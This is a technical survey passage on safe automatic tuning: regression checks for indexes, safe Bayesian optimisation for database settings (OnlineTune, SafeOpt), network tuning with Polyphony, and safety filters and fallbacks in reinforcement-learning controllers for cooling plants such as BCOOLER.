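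These are two of the method's better results. Wu, Dutt and colleagues give results for each workload instead of an overall share of regressions caught. On Real-LO, a machine-learning detector did better in the one-shot test. The method can also miss a regression if no step in the old plan matches one of the join's inputs, because it then has no actual row count to use. If it corrects the new join but can't find the equivalent join in the old plan, it may reject a useful index. It is not designed to find regressions with other causes.

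*AI Meets AI* (Ding, Das and colleagues, 2019) proposed the machine-learning detector, which learns from the execution records of automatically indexed databases. Wu, Dutt and colleagues trained this detector and two newer designs on all but one workload, then tested them on the one left out. The two newer designs had higher accuracy, but in almost every workload they caught no regressions. Regressions are so rare that always predicting "no regression" would have been right for 678 of the 724 one-shot queries (94%), so accuracy is a poor measure of whether a detector protects users.

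*AMAZe* (2025), an index advisor built from several language-model agents, is designed to make such predictions less dependent on the training databases. It describes workloads in terms that don't depend on a particular database, and predicts whether the workload as a whole will regress. Because the prediction covers the whole workload, it could still be "no regression" when one query slows badly but many small improvements outweigh it.

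### What a reversal does not recover

Removing an index can't undo the slow queries that users have experienced. If a query runs 1,000 times an hour and the service takes 30 minutes to detect the regression, about 500 executions will be slow. A less common query may stay slow for up to three days before the comparison ends. Building the index also uses processor time and disk capacity. Azure doesn't cancel a build that has started, so if traffic rises unexpectedly, users' queries may have to compete with the build for these resources. Removing the index then adds more work. In Oracle's database, for example, a saved plan that uses a removed index can no longer run, so the optimizer must immediately make new plans for the affected queries.

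The comparison can also be wrong. All users of a database normally share its indexes, so the service can't run a canary that gives an index to 1% of them and keeps the rest as a control group. A change in the data or traffic can therefore make an index look better or worse than it is.

Queries that don't run during the comparison don't affect the decision. A randomly timed 72-hour comparison has about a 10% chance of including a monthly report and less than a 1% chance of including an annual one. The service may therefore approve an index that makes the year-end accounting queries far slower, and nobody will notice until those queries run in December.

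Oracle keeps its record of past statements for 373 days, just over a year, partly for this reason. The record also protects useful indexes from removal. Azure has an option, off by default, to delete indexes that no query has used for 90 days. On the service tiers where this applies, the option could remove an index that only an annual report needs.

An index can also pass the comparison and cause a regression later. In the join example, the index helps as long as fewer than 10,000 orders match. A growing shop may reach that number months after the service stops monitoring the index.

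Azure has a separate protection for such cases. Microsoft's *Automatic tuning* describes how the database can force a query to use an earlier plan if it estimates that this would save more than 10 seconds of processor time, or if the newer plan produces more errors. The database then checks that the forced plan is better. This protection is on by default and continues after the index's comparison period. Forcing a plan is also more precise than removing the index, because other queries can keep using the index. Oracle takes a similar approach when an index slows a single query.

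Forcing a plan doesn't help with slower writes, because the database still has to update the index. It also requires a record of a good earlier plan, which doesn't exist for a query that first ran after the index was built.

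## Cloud database settings: searching only where performance is predicted to be safe

An index tuner makes one change at a time and can undo it. A database also has dozens of settings, such as how much memory to reserve for recently read data and how many queries may run at once. The best value for one setting often depends on the others, so a tuner has to search combinations of settings, and it can test only a tiny share of them. Safe Bayesian optimisation limits the search to a safe set, the settings that its model predicts will perform acceptably. Engineers fixed AdaptR4j's safe menu in advance, but a safe set grows as the tuner collects measurements.

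Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to live databases in *Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases*. They believed their system, OnlineTune, was the first to take safety into account when tuning the settings of a live database.

### Tuned settings that fell behind the default in 75 minutes

Earlier learning-based tuners tested candidate configurations one after another by replaying recorded queries on a test copy of the database. This usually took hours or days, while the live database kept changing. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a database almost tripled in size during 33 hours of TPC-C, a standard benchmark that simulates a company's order processing. They also took the best configurations that two tuners had found for a fixed workload and gradually changed the mix of transactions. These configurations beat the default at first but performed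 worse than it after 75 minutes.

Using the same tuners directly on a live database would avoid the delay, but 50% to 70% of their trials performed worse than the default. Two trials hung the system because the tuner allocated more memory than the machine had. Such trials would waste time on a copy of the database, but they wouldn't affect the live one.

OnlineTune therefore sets a performance floor for trials, which should perform at least as well as the default settings would under the current workload. The database isn't running the default during a trial, so the floor has to be estimated from past records or from time spent measuring the default. If the estimate is too low, the tuner can accept settings that perform worse than the default. For example, if the default would now process 120 transactions a second but the estimate is still 100, a candidate that processes 105 would pass despite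 being 12.5% worse.

### Predicting a setting from its neighbors

The model in Bayesian optimisation is usually a Gaussian process, which predicts the mean and standard deviation of performance for every setting. It assumes that similar settings perform similarly, and a formula called the kernel sets how quickly that similarity fades with distance. The standard deviation is small near measured settings, and the prediction returns to what it was before any measurements as the distance from them grows.

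The tuner scores each setting and measures the one with the highest score next. The score is often the predicted mean plus a bonus for uncertainty, as in LinUCB. If the bonus is twice the standard deviation, a setting predicted at 95 ± 10 transactions a second scores 115 and beats one predicted at 108 ± 2, which scores 112. The tuner would try the first setting even though it will probably perform below 100.

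SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced, first removes the settings that might be unsafe. In its simplest form, the tuner may try a setting only if

mean − β × standard deviation ≥ threshold.

With a threshold of 100 and β = 2, the tuner rejects a setting predicted at 105 ± 4 because its lower bound, 105 − 2 × 4 = 97, is below the threshold. It accepts a setting predicted at 103 ± 1, whose lower bound is 103 − 2 × 1 = 101. The rejected setting has the higher predicted performance, but the prediction is still too uncertain for the setting to count as safe.

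The main version of SafeOpt also uses a known limit on how fast performance can change between settings. Sui and colleagues note that the confidence bounds alone can work in practice. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used this simpler version to tune small four-rotor aircraft.

### How the safe set grows

The search has to start from at least one setting known to be safe. Suppose a database with 8 GB of buffer memory processes 110 transactions a second, and the threshold is 100. The model's initial prediction is 100 ± 10 for every setting, measurements have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between two settings d gigabytes apart is exp(−d²/32). With β = 2, the tuner accepts 9 GB and rejects 10 GB. It then tries 9 GB and measures 112.

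| Buffer memory | Prediction after measuring 8 GB | Lower bound | Prediction after also measuring 9 GB | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 GB | 109.6 ± 2.6 | 104.3 | 111.7 ± 0.9 | 109.8 |
| 10 GB | 108.7 ± 4.8 | 99.2 | 112.4 ± 2.0 | 108.3 |
| 11 GB | 107.5 ± 6.6 | 94.3 | 112.2 ± 3.5 | 105.2 |
| 12 GB | 106.0 ± 8.0 | 90.1 | 111.2 ± 5.1 | 101.0 |
| 13 GB | 104.5 ± 8.9 | 86.7 | 109.6 ± 6.7 | 96.3 |

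One good trial extends the safe set from 9 GB to 12 GB. The tuner can then try 12 GB, and the result may extend the set to 13 GB or more.

SafeOpt tests whichever setting is most uncertain among the safe settings that might be the best and those whose measurement might enlarge the safe set. The second group matters because SafeOpt may need to test mediocre settings before it can establish that a much better one is safe. In simulations by Sui and colleagues, a simpler method that always tried the most promising safe setting sometimes got stuck because it never tested the mediocre settings at the edge of the safe set.

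The search in the table can begin because the default performs 10% better than the threshold requires. If the threshold equals the default's own performance, as in OnlineTune's tests, any uncertainty about a neighboring setting puts its lower bound below the threshold, because the model predicts that the setting will perform about as well as the default. An operator may therefore have to set the threshold slightly below the default's performance or accept that some early trials will perform slightly worse than the default.

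### What OnlineTune does every three minutes

OnlineTune repeats the following steps, by default every three minutes:

1. It describes the current workload as a list of numbers.
2. It selects a Gaussian process trained on similar workloads.
3. It lists candidate configurations within a small region around the best one so far.
4. It removes candidates whose lower bound is not above the floor.
5. It removes candidates that break expert rules.
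6. It applies one of the remaining candidates. Usually this is the one with the highest upper bound, but sometimes it is an uncertain one at the edge of the safe set.
7. It measures performance for the rest of the interval and updates the model.

The workload description includes the rate at which queries arrive and a neural network's numerical summary of their text. It also includes three estimates from the database's query optimizer: how many rows the queries will examine, what share of those rows they will filter out, and whether they will use an index. These estimates reveal changes in the data. Zhang and colleagues left out other details of the query plans because those details also depend on the previous configuration.

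The Gaussian process adds an effect of the workload to an effect of the configuration, so a single model ranks configurations in the same order for every workload. A busier period only moves all the predictions up or down by the same amount. OnlineTune groups similar workloads and fits a separate model to each group, so it can still learn that different workloads need different settings. Grouping also keeps the calculation fast, because the time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

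The small region in step 3 is a trust region, an area around the best known configuration in which the model's predictions are likely to be reliable. SafeOpt checks every candidate on a list, which is impossible for all combinations of 40 settings, since even ten values per setting would give 10⁴⁰ candidates. OnlineTune's region initially extends about 5% of each setting's range from the center. It doubles after several successive improvements and halves after several failures. When the region has no untried safe candidates, or several trials in a row have failed, OnlineTune searches along a line through the best known configuration, either in a random direction or along one important setting.

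The expert rules come from MysqlTuner, an existing tool that suggests ranges for MySQL settings. Such rules can prevent errors that the model would otherwise learn about only by making them, such as allocating more memory than the machine has. However, OnlineTune can overrule them. If the model repeatedly recommends configurations that a rule forbids, OnlineTune tries one. After enough of these trials are safe, it relaxes the rule. This helps when a rule is too strict, but an operator would not want it for a physical limit like total memory. Zhang and colleagues allow a different threshold for each rule, so operators can make the rules they trust most harder to relax.

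### Compared with tuners that had no safe set

Zhang and colleagues tested OnlineTune on MySQL 5.7, running on a server with eight virtual processors and 16 GB of memory. OnlineTune adjusted 40 settings, all of which can change without a restart. Each test lasted 400 intervals, or 20 hours, and the mix of queries kept changing. The workloads were TPC-C, JOB (a set of complex analytical queries) and a benchmark based on Twitter.

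The competitors included four learning-based tuners, which used ordinary Bayesian optimisation, reinforcement learning and related methods. They were designed to tune copies of a database, but in this test they ran directly on the changing workload. A trial counted as unsafe if it performed worse than the default that experienced administrators had chosen. Between 22.2% and 97.8% of the four tuners' trials were unsafe. OnlineTune made 91.0% to 99.5% fewer unsafe recommendations than they did and caused no system failures, while the others caused several.

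The table shows how much more work the database did over the whole test with OnlineTune, including the time spent on trials. For JOB, the measure is total execution time.

| Compared with | OnlineTune's improvement |
|---|---|
| MySQL's factory default | 54.3% to 93.8% |
| The administrators' default | 16.2% to 21.9% |
| MysqlTuner's rules alone | 10.1% to 19.7% |
| The four learning-based tuners | 14.4% to 165.3% |

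The improvement of up to 165.3% partly reflects how much performance the other tuners lost in bad trials. An operator who already has a sensible default should expect an improvement closer to the one in the second row. The reduction in unsafe trials is also relative to tuners built for copies of a database, where a bad trial harms nobody, so it doesn't show how OnlineTune compares with other safe methods.

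OnlineTune performed 39.4% better than the administrators' default on six hours of a real application's workload. It applied several unsafe configurations at the beginning, all within 10% of the default's performance.

Removing the model's safety check from OnlineTune led to far more unsafe recommendations than removing the expert rules, which cover only a few of the ways a configuration can go wrong. Letting it search the whole configuration space instead of a small region also led to more unsafe trials.

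Avoiding settings predicted to be unsafe can slow the search. On an unchanging TPC-C workload, OnlineTune needed 176 trials (almost nine hours) to come within 10% of the estimated best configuration, while ordinary Bayesian optimisation needed 74. OnlineTune was faster on the Twitter workload, though, with 129 trials against 158, and on JOB ordinary Bayesian optimisation never came within 10%.

*Safe Exploration for Dynamic Computer Systems Optimization* (Kim, 2022) uses a similar approach to allocate hardware to data-processing jobs under a power limit. Its system, SCOPE, broke the limit up to 45.88 times less often than methods that only minimized latency, with similar latency. Kim describes the violations as "almost zero", so SCOPE did not eliminate them either.

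### Unsafe trials in 2,862 of 10,000 runs

SafeOpt formally guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial in the run meets the threshold. The guarantee requires a safe start, a fixed relation between settings and performance, bounded measurement noise, a known limit B on how sharply performance can vary, and a large enough β.

Sui and colleagues' formula for β is

β² = 2B + 300 γ ln³(t/δ),

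where t is the number of trials so far and γ measures how much t measurements can reveal about the function. With ten trials, δ = 5% and γ = 1, β is at least 211. The tuner would then reject a setting predicted at 150 ± 1 when the threshold is 100, so it could hardly explore.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of replaced the formula for β with a rule of thumb, such as β = 2, 3 or 4, which invalidates the guarantee. To see whether this matters in practice, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one artificial function with random safe starting points. They also tried a newer formula for β, with δ set to 1%, that is much less cautious than the original but still valid.

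| How the runs set β | Runs with an unsafe trial, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Newer formula, with B set to 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Newer formula, with B at its true value of 10 | 0 |

The guarantee allows about 100 unsafe runs in 10,000. The newer formula adds B directly to β, so the correct value of B gave a β above 10, five times the usual rule of thumb. These results come from a single function that the researchers generated to fit the model, and real systems could do better or worse. But they show that a wrong smoothness assumption can make the guarantee fail even when everything else is right.

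Choosing a very large B for safety can leave the tuner unable to try new settings. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) say in a later summary, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive B from what they know about a system. *PACSBO* (2024) instead estimates B from the measurements. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) goes further and proves a safety guarantee for an algorithm that makes such estimates.

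Fiedler and colleagues propose a different solution called LoSBO. It ignores the Gaussian process when deciding what is safe and uses only two limits: E, the largest possible measurement error, and L, the fastest that performance can change per unit of distance. The tuner may try a setting if

measured performance nearby − E − L × distance ≥ threshold.

If a database with 8 GB of buffer memory processes 110 transactions a second, E is 2 and L is 2 per gigabyte, then every setting within 4 GB of that is safe, since it would process at least 110 − 2 − 8 = 100 transactions a second. This is certain if both limits are correct. Engineers can often derive such limits for a machine from physics, but this is harder for a database because a burst of traffic can disturb a measurement by an unpredictable amount.

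### Settings that are not smooth, quick measurements and changing workloads

The MySQL setting thread_concurrency clearly breaks the smoothness assumption. It limits how many threads can work inside the storage engine at once, but its default value of 0 means "no limit". A Gaussian process treats 1 as almost identical to 0, although 1 restricts the database to a single thread. When Zhang and colleagues removed the expert rules, OnlineTune tended to try values like 1, and performance dropped. The rules prevent this by excluding limits below half the number of processors, which ruled out limits of one, two or three threads on the test server.

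Short trials give noisy measurements. With five-second intervals, performance varied considerably even when the configuration stayed the same, and OnlineTune made more unsafe recommendations than it did with one-minute intervals. A three-minute interval contains 36 five-second ones, so averaging over it would reduce the standard deviation by a factor of six if their errors were independent. But a bad configuration would also affect users for 36 times as long.

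SafeOpt has a problem with changing workloads. It never widens a confidence interval, so a setting classified as safe stays in the safe set permanently, which is correct only if performance never changes. SafeOpt also assumes that one trial doesn't affect the next, but a database may need time to reload data from disk after its memory allocation changes.

OnlineTune can reassess a configuration when the workload changes or after a bad trial, but it needs some experience with the new workload first. In one test, Zhang and colleagues alternated TPC-C and JOB every 100 intervals and measured p99 latency. After the first switch to JOB, several trials slightly exceeded the latency threshold. After a later switch to JOB, OnlineTune reused its earlier measurements and found suitable configurations faster. OnlineTune describes the workload at the start of each interval, so a sudden change a few seconds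 later can leave the database with an unsuitable configuration for almost three minutes.

*Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) deals with changes that an agent can't observe and that arise because other agents are adjusting their own settings at the same time. The method includes time as an input to the Gaussian process, so it can predict drift one step ahead. It still requires a known limit on how sharply performance can vary, and Tokmak, Schön and Baumann tested it only in simulation.

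### Safe settings on the far side of an unsafe gap

Even a perfect safe search may miss the best setting. Suppose buffer sizes from 4 to 12 GB are safe, sizes from 13 to 20 GB are not, and 24 GB performs best. A tuner that starts at 8 GB expands its safe set to 12 GB and stops. It would have to test an unsafe size to learn that performance recovers above 20 GB.

SafeOpt is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal setting only among those it can reach through safe steps. Sui and colleagues prove that this limitation is unavoidable under their assumptions, because measurements inside the reachable region can't establish that a setting outside it is safe.

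An operator can supply a second safe starting point, perhaps from a test on a copy of the database or from another customer's database with a similar workload. *GoSafe* (2021), an extension of SafeOpt for robots, aims to find the best safe setting overall. It can rely on a backup controller, as Fiedler and colleagues note, but the controller is useful only if it takes over before the damage occurs.

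### Polyphony: staying close to the best known setting

Some later systems keep the trust region but drop the requirement that a setting's lower bound exceed a threshold. *Prediction-Guided Control in Data Center Networks* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, January 2026) describes one such system, Polyphony, which adjusts nine network settings for three classes of traffic. Each class has an SLO for its p99 slowdown, where slowdown is the time a transfer takes divided by the time it would take on an empty network.

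Polyphony begins with a fast simulator that predicts these slowdowns with an average error of about 18%. When Zhao and colleagues applied the simulator's best configuration directly, all three classes missed their SLOs, although another configuration could have met them all. Polyphony therefore trains a Gaussian process on the simulator's errors. For example, if the simulator underestimated the overall cost by 0.3 at one configuration, the corrected predictions for similar configurations rise by nearly 0.3.

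These corrections are reliable only near configurations that Polyphony has already measured, so it searches mainly within a trust region around the best one. Candidates outside the region are allowed, but one at distance d beyond the boundary loses 10,000 × d² from its score, which is 1 at a distance of 0.01 and 100 at a distance of 0.1.

A trust region limits how far the settings move, but not how much performance can fall. If the best configuration uses 95% of a server's memory, a small change could push usage past 100% and hang the machine. SafeOpt would reject that change if its model correctly predicted the risk, but a trust region would allow it because the new settings are close to the best configuration.

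Polyphony's score can also favor the riskier of two candidates. It uses expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best measured result, counting worse results as zero. If the predicted mean equals the best result so far, expected improvement is about 0.4 times the standard deviation. A candidate with a standard deviation of 0.5 therefore scores 0.20, while one with 0.1 scores 0.04. The first could turn out much worse, but that possibility doesn't lower its score. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian optimisation does not guarantee safety, and do not prove a limit on the probability of missing an SLO.

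The trust region still helped in their experiments. On a small network of real machines, Polyphony met loose SLOs after 3.7 minutes and tight ones after 9.5. When the researchers removed the trust region, the settings swung between extremes and two of the three classes missed their SLOs early on. SelfTune, a reinforcement learning tuner without a simulator, did not meet all three SLOs within an hour at any level of strictness. In larger simulated networks, Polyphony met the SLOs in 19 of 24 scenarios.

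Polyphony's results depended heavily on the quality of the simulator. With a slower simulator whose average error was 62%, Polyphony took 38 minutes to meet the loose SLOs and did not meet the stricter ones within the hour.

After a sudden change in traffic, the old best configuration may no longer be a good center for the search. If performance stays much worse than the recent best for several rounds, Polyphony centers the search on the current configuration instead, even if that configuration doesn't meet the SLOs. In a two-hour test, Zhao and colleagues changed the traffic every 30 minutes, and Polyphony met its SLOs again within 15 minutes of each change. Until it recovers, some users could experience slower transfers than the SLOs allow.

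## Cooling plants: filtering out actions predicted to break limits

OnlineTune removes database settings that its model predicts will perform badly. A controller for a cooling plant can filter its actions similarly, but it has to look further ahead, because water that is cold enough now may be too warm in ten minutes. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials of such a controller, called BCOOLER, by DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplies building management systems.

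### The plant and its existing controller

One trial took place at a university, where the plant cooled several buildings. The other was in a complex with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. In both, cold water circulates through the buildings, absorbs heat from the air and returns to the plant. A chiller, which works like a large refrigerator, moves the heat into a separate loop of water, and cooling towers outside release the heat by evaporation. Running the towers harder takes more electricity, but it makes the water colder, so the chillers use less. The best balance depends on the weather and how much cooling the buildings need.

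The baseline was Trane's set of fixed rules, which decide which machines run and give each one a setpoint, a target that the machine's own controls try to reach. BCOOLER took over these choices and revised them every five minutes. At one facility, each action had 12 dimensions:

- a water temperature for each of three chillers, one for the cooling towers, and one for "free cooling", in which cold weather cools the water without the chillers' compressors
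- the flow of water to the towers, and the pressure difference that drives the chilled water
- the number of chillers running normally, chillers in free cooling, cooling towers, tower-side pumps and chilled-water pumps.

### Limits on actions and limits on readings

BCOOLER could guarantee that it stayed within all 59 limits on its actions. One such limit might cap a chiller's setpoint at 42°F (5.6°C).

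Another 24 limits applied to sensor readings. For example, the supply water had to stay at or below 45°F. Like the latency of a web service, these readings depend partly on outside conditions, so BCOOLER could only predict them.

Researchers often describe such problems as constrained Markov decision processes. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a limit. In its usual form, the agent looks for the policy that solves

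maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dᵢ for every i,

where E is the average over all the ways a run could go, rₜ is the reward at step t, cᵢ is a cost that depends on the state sₜ and action aₜ, and dᵢ is the limit on that cost's total. For BCOOLER, the state was a list of 50 sensor readings and the reward was the plant's energy use over five minutes, with a minus sign.

Luo and colleagues limited individual readings rather than their average, because an average can hide rare but severe breaches. For example, the highest supply temperature over the coming period had to be at most 45°F.

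### One five-minute decision

BCOOLER goes through these steps:

1. It reads the sensors.
2. It lists about 100,000 candidate actions that satisfy all the limits on actions. Most are close to the current settings, and a few are further away.
3. Ten neural networks predict the results of each candidate over the next 15 minutes. They predict average power use and, for each limited reading, its highest or lowest value.
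4. It discards every candidate for which mean + α × standard deviation exceeds an upper limit. The mean and standard deviation are those of the ten predictions, and α is 1. For a lower limit, the margin is applied in the other direction.
5. It picks one of the remaining candidates and sends it to the building management system, which runs its own safety checks and may modify the action.

The ten networks have the same design but different random starting values, and they process the training records in different orders. Where the records don't settle what will happen, the networks' predictions tend to differ, so the standard deviation of the predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty.

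Suppose that only three candidates exist and the supply water must stay at or below 45°F.

| Candidate | Predicted power | Predicted highest temperature | Temperature plus margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 390 ± 5 kW | 44.2 ± 0.3°F | 44.5°F | Keep |
| B | 395 ± 30 kW | 44.1 ± 0.6°F | 44.7°F | Keep |
| C | 360 ± 10 kW | 44.8 ± 0.5°F | 45.3°F | Discard |

Candidate C would use the least power, and its predicted temperature is below the limit, but the prediction is too uncertain.

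In 95% of decisions, BCOOLER exploits by adding the standard deviation to each action's predicted power and choosing the lowest result, which is A (395 kW, against 425 kW for B). In the other 5%, or about 14 decisions in a full day, it explores by subtracting the standard deviation and choosing at random, with lower results more likely to be picked. This favors actions whose power use is uncertain, so B (365 kW) becomes more likely than A (385 kW). An exploratory action may waste electricity, but it has to pass the same filter as any other, and that filter always counts uncertainty about a reading that has a limit against the action.

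### Why the filter depends on accurate predictions

Luo and colleagues say that BCOOLER keeps readings within their limits only if its prediction model is correct. They chose this design because they could not guarantee future readings and found it very hard to get operators to quantify how bad each breach would be.

The margin gives only limited protection against errors. If prediction errors followed a normal distribution with the ensemble's standard deviation, an action that only just passed the filter would break the limit 16% of the time. The search also tends to find such actions, because warmer water usually takes less energy to produce. The remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use is therefore often close to the temperature limit, and it may have passed the filter because the networks underestimated its temperature.

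Ten networks can also make similar wrong predictions, since they are trained on the same records. The standard deviation is then small, and the margin almost disappears.

One of BCOOLER's successes shows how a change in the plant could cause this. The temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, so a setpoint of 45°F produced water that measured 43°F in the pipe. BCOOLER learned to use a setpoint of 47°F, which saved energy and kept the supply at its 45°F limit. If a technician then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would produce water at 47°F. The networks might keep predicting 45°F until they had enough new records, so the filter would keep approving the action. Luo and colleagues saw sensors drift and then jump when someone recalibrated them.

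The filter also can't detect harm that appears after its 15-minute horizon. Each chiller could switch on and off at most once every two hours to avoid wear, so switching one off safely required a two-hour forecast. The researchers used rules based on engineers' knowledge and past data, rather than the networks, to decide how many chillers to run.

### Old records that never varied the settings

BCOOLER was first trained on less than a year of records from when the fixed rules ran the plant. Learning a policy from existing records, without trying new actions, is called offline reinforcement learning. It avoids risky trials but has the overlap problem described earlier for evaluating policies from logs. BCOOLER's records had this problem because the rules always made the same choice in the same conditions, and many settings hardly changed.

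The networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the cooling load, and their predictions barely responded to the actions. Their average error on the old records was low, so the usual accuracy check did not reveal the problem. But if a network predicts the same temperature for every candidate action, the filter is useless because it will keep them all or discard them all.

Luo and colleagues found the fault by testing how the predictions changed when they altered one setting at a time. For example, past data showed that at a load of 200 tons of cooling (about 700 kW), one chiller uses less power than two, while at 800 tons two use less than one. A good network should reproduce both results. The team assembled a few dozen such relationships and used the average mismatch between them and a new model's predictions as the main test of whether to deploy it. They then restricted each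 network's inputs to force it to use the actions, even when this increased its error on the old records.

Some relationships were still wrong, including the effect of the tower-side pumps on energy use. The remedy was to train only on data from BCOOLER's own time in control, although the fixed rules had produced about ten times as much data. The filter's most useful data therefore came from live operation, at about 300 records a day, and was scarcest at the start, when it was most needed. Facility managers expected BCOOLER to match the fixed rules within a few weeks.

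### Energy savings of 9% and 13%

An operator can't run a canary on 1% of a chiller plant, so Luo and colleagues alternated the controllers daily for three months at each site to ensure that both ran in similar weather and under similar demand. They left out the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller might still be affecting the plant, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

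BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the fixed rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had improved the rules before the trials, so the saving over a typical plant might be larger. BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and at high loads, when the equipment runs near its maximum and the system has few choices. The trials took place as the weather was changing between warm and cool, so the saving may be smaller in a hot summer.

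The results for safety are less precise. In one of the trials, BCOOLER kept within the limits on sensor readings most of the time, about as often as the fixed rules did. This suggests that it was about as safe as those rules. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the team revised those limits with Trane.

It is also unclear how much the filter contributed. To measure that, the team would have had to run the plant for long periods with and without the filter, and they did not have time to do this for any of their protections.

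### Returning control to the fixed rules

The fixed rules controlled each plant by default, and BCOOLER took over only when an operator turned a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. The researchers and Trane could also switch BCOOLER off at any time, and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand.

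Sometimes the filter discarded every candidate because the limits contradicted each other. Suppose one limit keeps all chiller setpoints at 44°F or above and another keeps the supply water at 43°F or below. If the sensors agree, no action can satisfy both. In such cases, BCOOLER gave control back to the fixed rules rather than look for the least harmful candidate. The team then worked out which limits conflicted and relaxed them with Trane's help. They also relaxed some limits after noticing that the fixed rules took actions BCOOLER was not allowed to take.

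Google already had similar protections in its own data centers. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a controller that uses neural networks to predict the effects of possible actions and eliminates those in which it has low confidence. The data center's local control system checks each instruction again before carrying it out. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system switches to a neutral state gradually, to avoid a sudden change in the equipment.

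A fallback controller starts with the plant as the agent left it, perhaps with water that is already warm or a chiller that has just stopped. It therefore needs to take over before the temperature reaches a dangerous level. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) suggests giving the learning agent a lower temperature cap than the operator's, which leaves time to respond.

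### Correcting an unsafe action

Dalal and colleagues' main proposal is a safety layer, a short calculation that changes the agent's chosen action just enough to bring it within the limits. BCOOLER instead discards an unsafe candidate action and picks another.

The safety layer predicts the next reading with a simple formula:

next reading = current reading + g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + …

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the parts of the action, and a neural network estimates from the current state how strongly each one affects the reading (g₁, g₂ and so on). If the prediction exceeds the limit, the layer subtracts k × g₁ from a₁, k × g₂ from a₂, and so on, where

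k = (predicted reading − limit) / (g₁² + g₂² + …).

Suppose the water is at 44°F and the limit is 45°F. The agent wants to raise a chiller's setpoint by 1°F and reduce the pump flow by 1.5 units. Each degree of setpoint adds 0.6°F to the next reading, and each unit of reduced flow adds 0.8°F. The prediction is 44 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 45.8°F, which is 0.8°F too high, so k is 0.8 / (0.6² + 0.8²) = 0.8. The layer therefore cuts the setpoint increase to 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52°F and the flow reduction to 1.5 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.86 units, which brings the prediction down to 45°F.

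This is much faster than scoring 100,000 candidates, but it is less suited to a whole chiller plant. The formula assumes that at most one limit requires a correction at a time, while BCOOLER had 24 limits on readings. It also requires settings that can change by any amount, but a plant can only run a whole number of pumps. It has no margin for uncertainty unless the operator builds one into the limit.

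Dalal and colleagues tested the layer in four simulated tasks, in which an agent had to steer a ball or a spaceship without touching the boundaries. With the layer, the agent never broke a limit in ten training runs of each task. They also tried a common alternative, subtracting a penalty from the reward when the agent came within a set distance of a boundary. At every distance they tried, the agent still broke the limits in a significant share of episodes. Wang, Cao and colleagues, in *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out the same weakness for data centers, where an agent that learns from penalties must experience enough unsafe states before it learns to avoid them.

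The record of zero breaches excludes the safety layer's training data, which came from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Each episode ended early if the agent broke a limit. A cooling plant would need another source of varied data, or a fallback controller to end each bad trial. Here too, varied data mattered more than accurate predictions. When the researchers kept one random action throughout each episode, the predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well.

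### Staying close to the existing controller in every run

The fixed rules can also guide the agent before anything goes wrong. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, require that at every step h of every run,

cost so far ≤ (1 + λ) × cost under the existing controller + h × b,

where λ and b are allowances that the operator chooses. Suppose the cost is the number of degrees above a target temperature, added up every five minutes. If the existing controller would have accumulated 10 in an hour, λ is 0.1 and b is 0.05, the agent may accumulate at most 11 + 12 × 0.05 = 11.6.

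This resembles the conservative bandit rule but must hold in every run, including the earliest, not just on average or with high probability. The agent can't observe what the cost would have been under the existing controller, so Yang and colleagues limit how far each action may differ from the one that controller would choose in the current state. They recalculate this limit at each step from the costs so far.

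Yang and colleagues' proof requires known limits on how sharply costs and the system's state can change. It also requires the effects of a small disturbance to stay bounded under the existing controller. They consider these assumptions reasonable for cooling systems, but their experiments were on scheduling computing work to reduce carbon emissions.

### Results from operating data centers

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the longest recent trials. During 2024 the controller ran for more than 2,000 hours in two server rooms of a commercial data center in China. It set the fan speeds and water valves of the units that blow cold air toward the servers. The operator first let it control four units in each room, then six, then all ten or eleven. Cooling became 14% to 21% more efficient, and the air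 reaching the servers never exceeded its 25°C limit.

The controller learned from 15 to 20 months of existing records and did not explore on the live system. It used a penalty in the reward instead of a filter. For each sensor that reads T degrees, the penalty is ln(1 + exp(T − 25)), multiplied by a weight. Before weighting, this is 0.13 at 23°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 2.13 at 27°C. Because the penalty starts to rise below the limit, the agent can learn to avoid high temperatures from records that contain no breaches. Training also discouraged actions far from those in the records, and the controller averaged its last five outputs to prevent sudden changes. These features may explain why a penalty worked here but failed in Dalal and colleagues' simulations.

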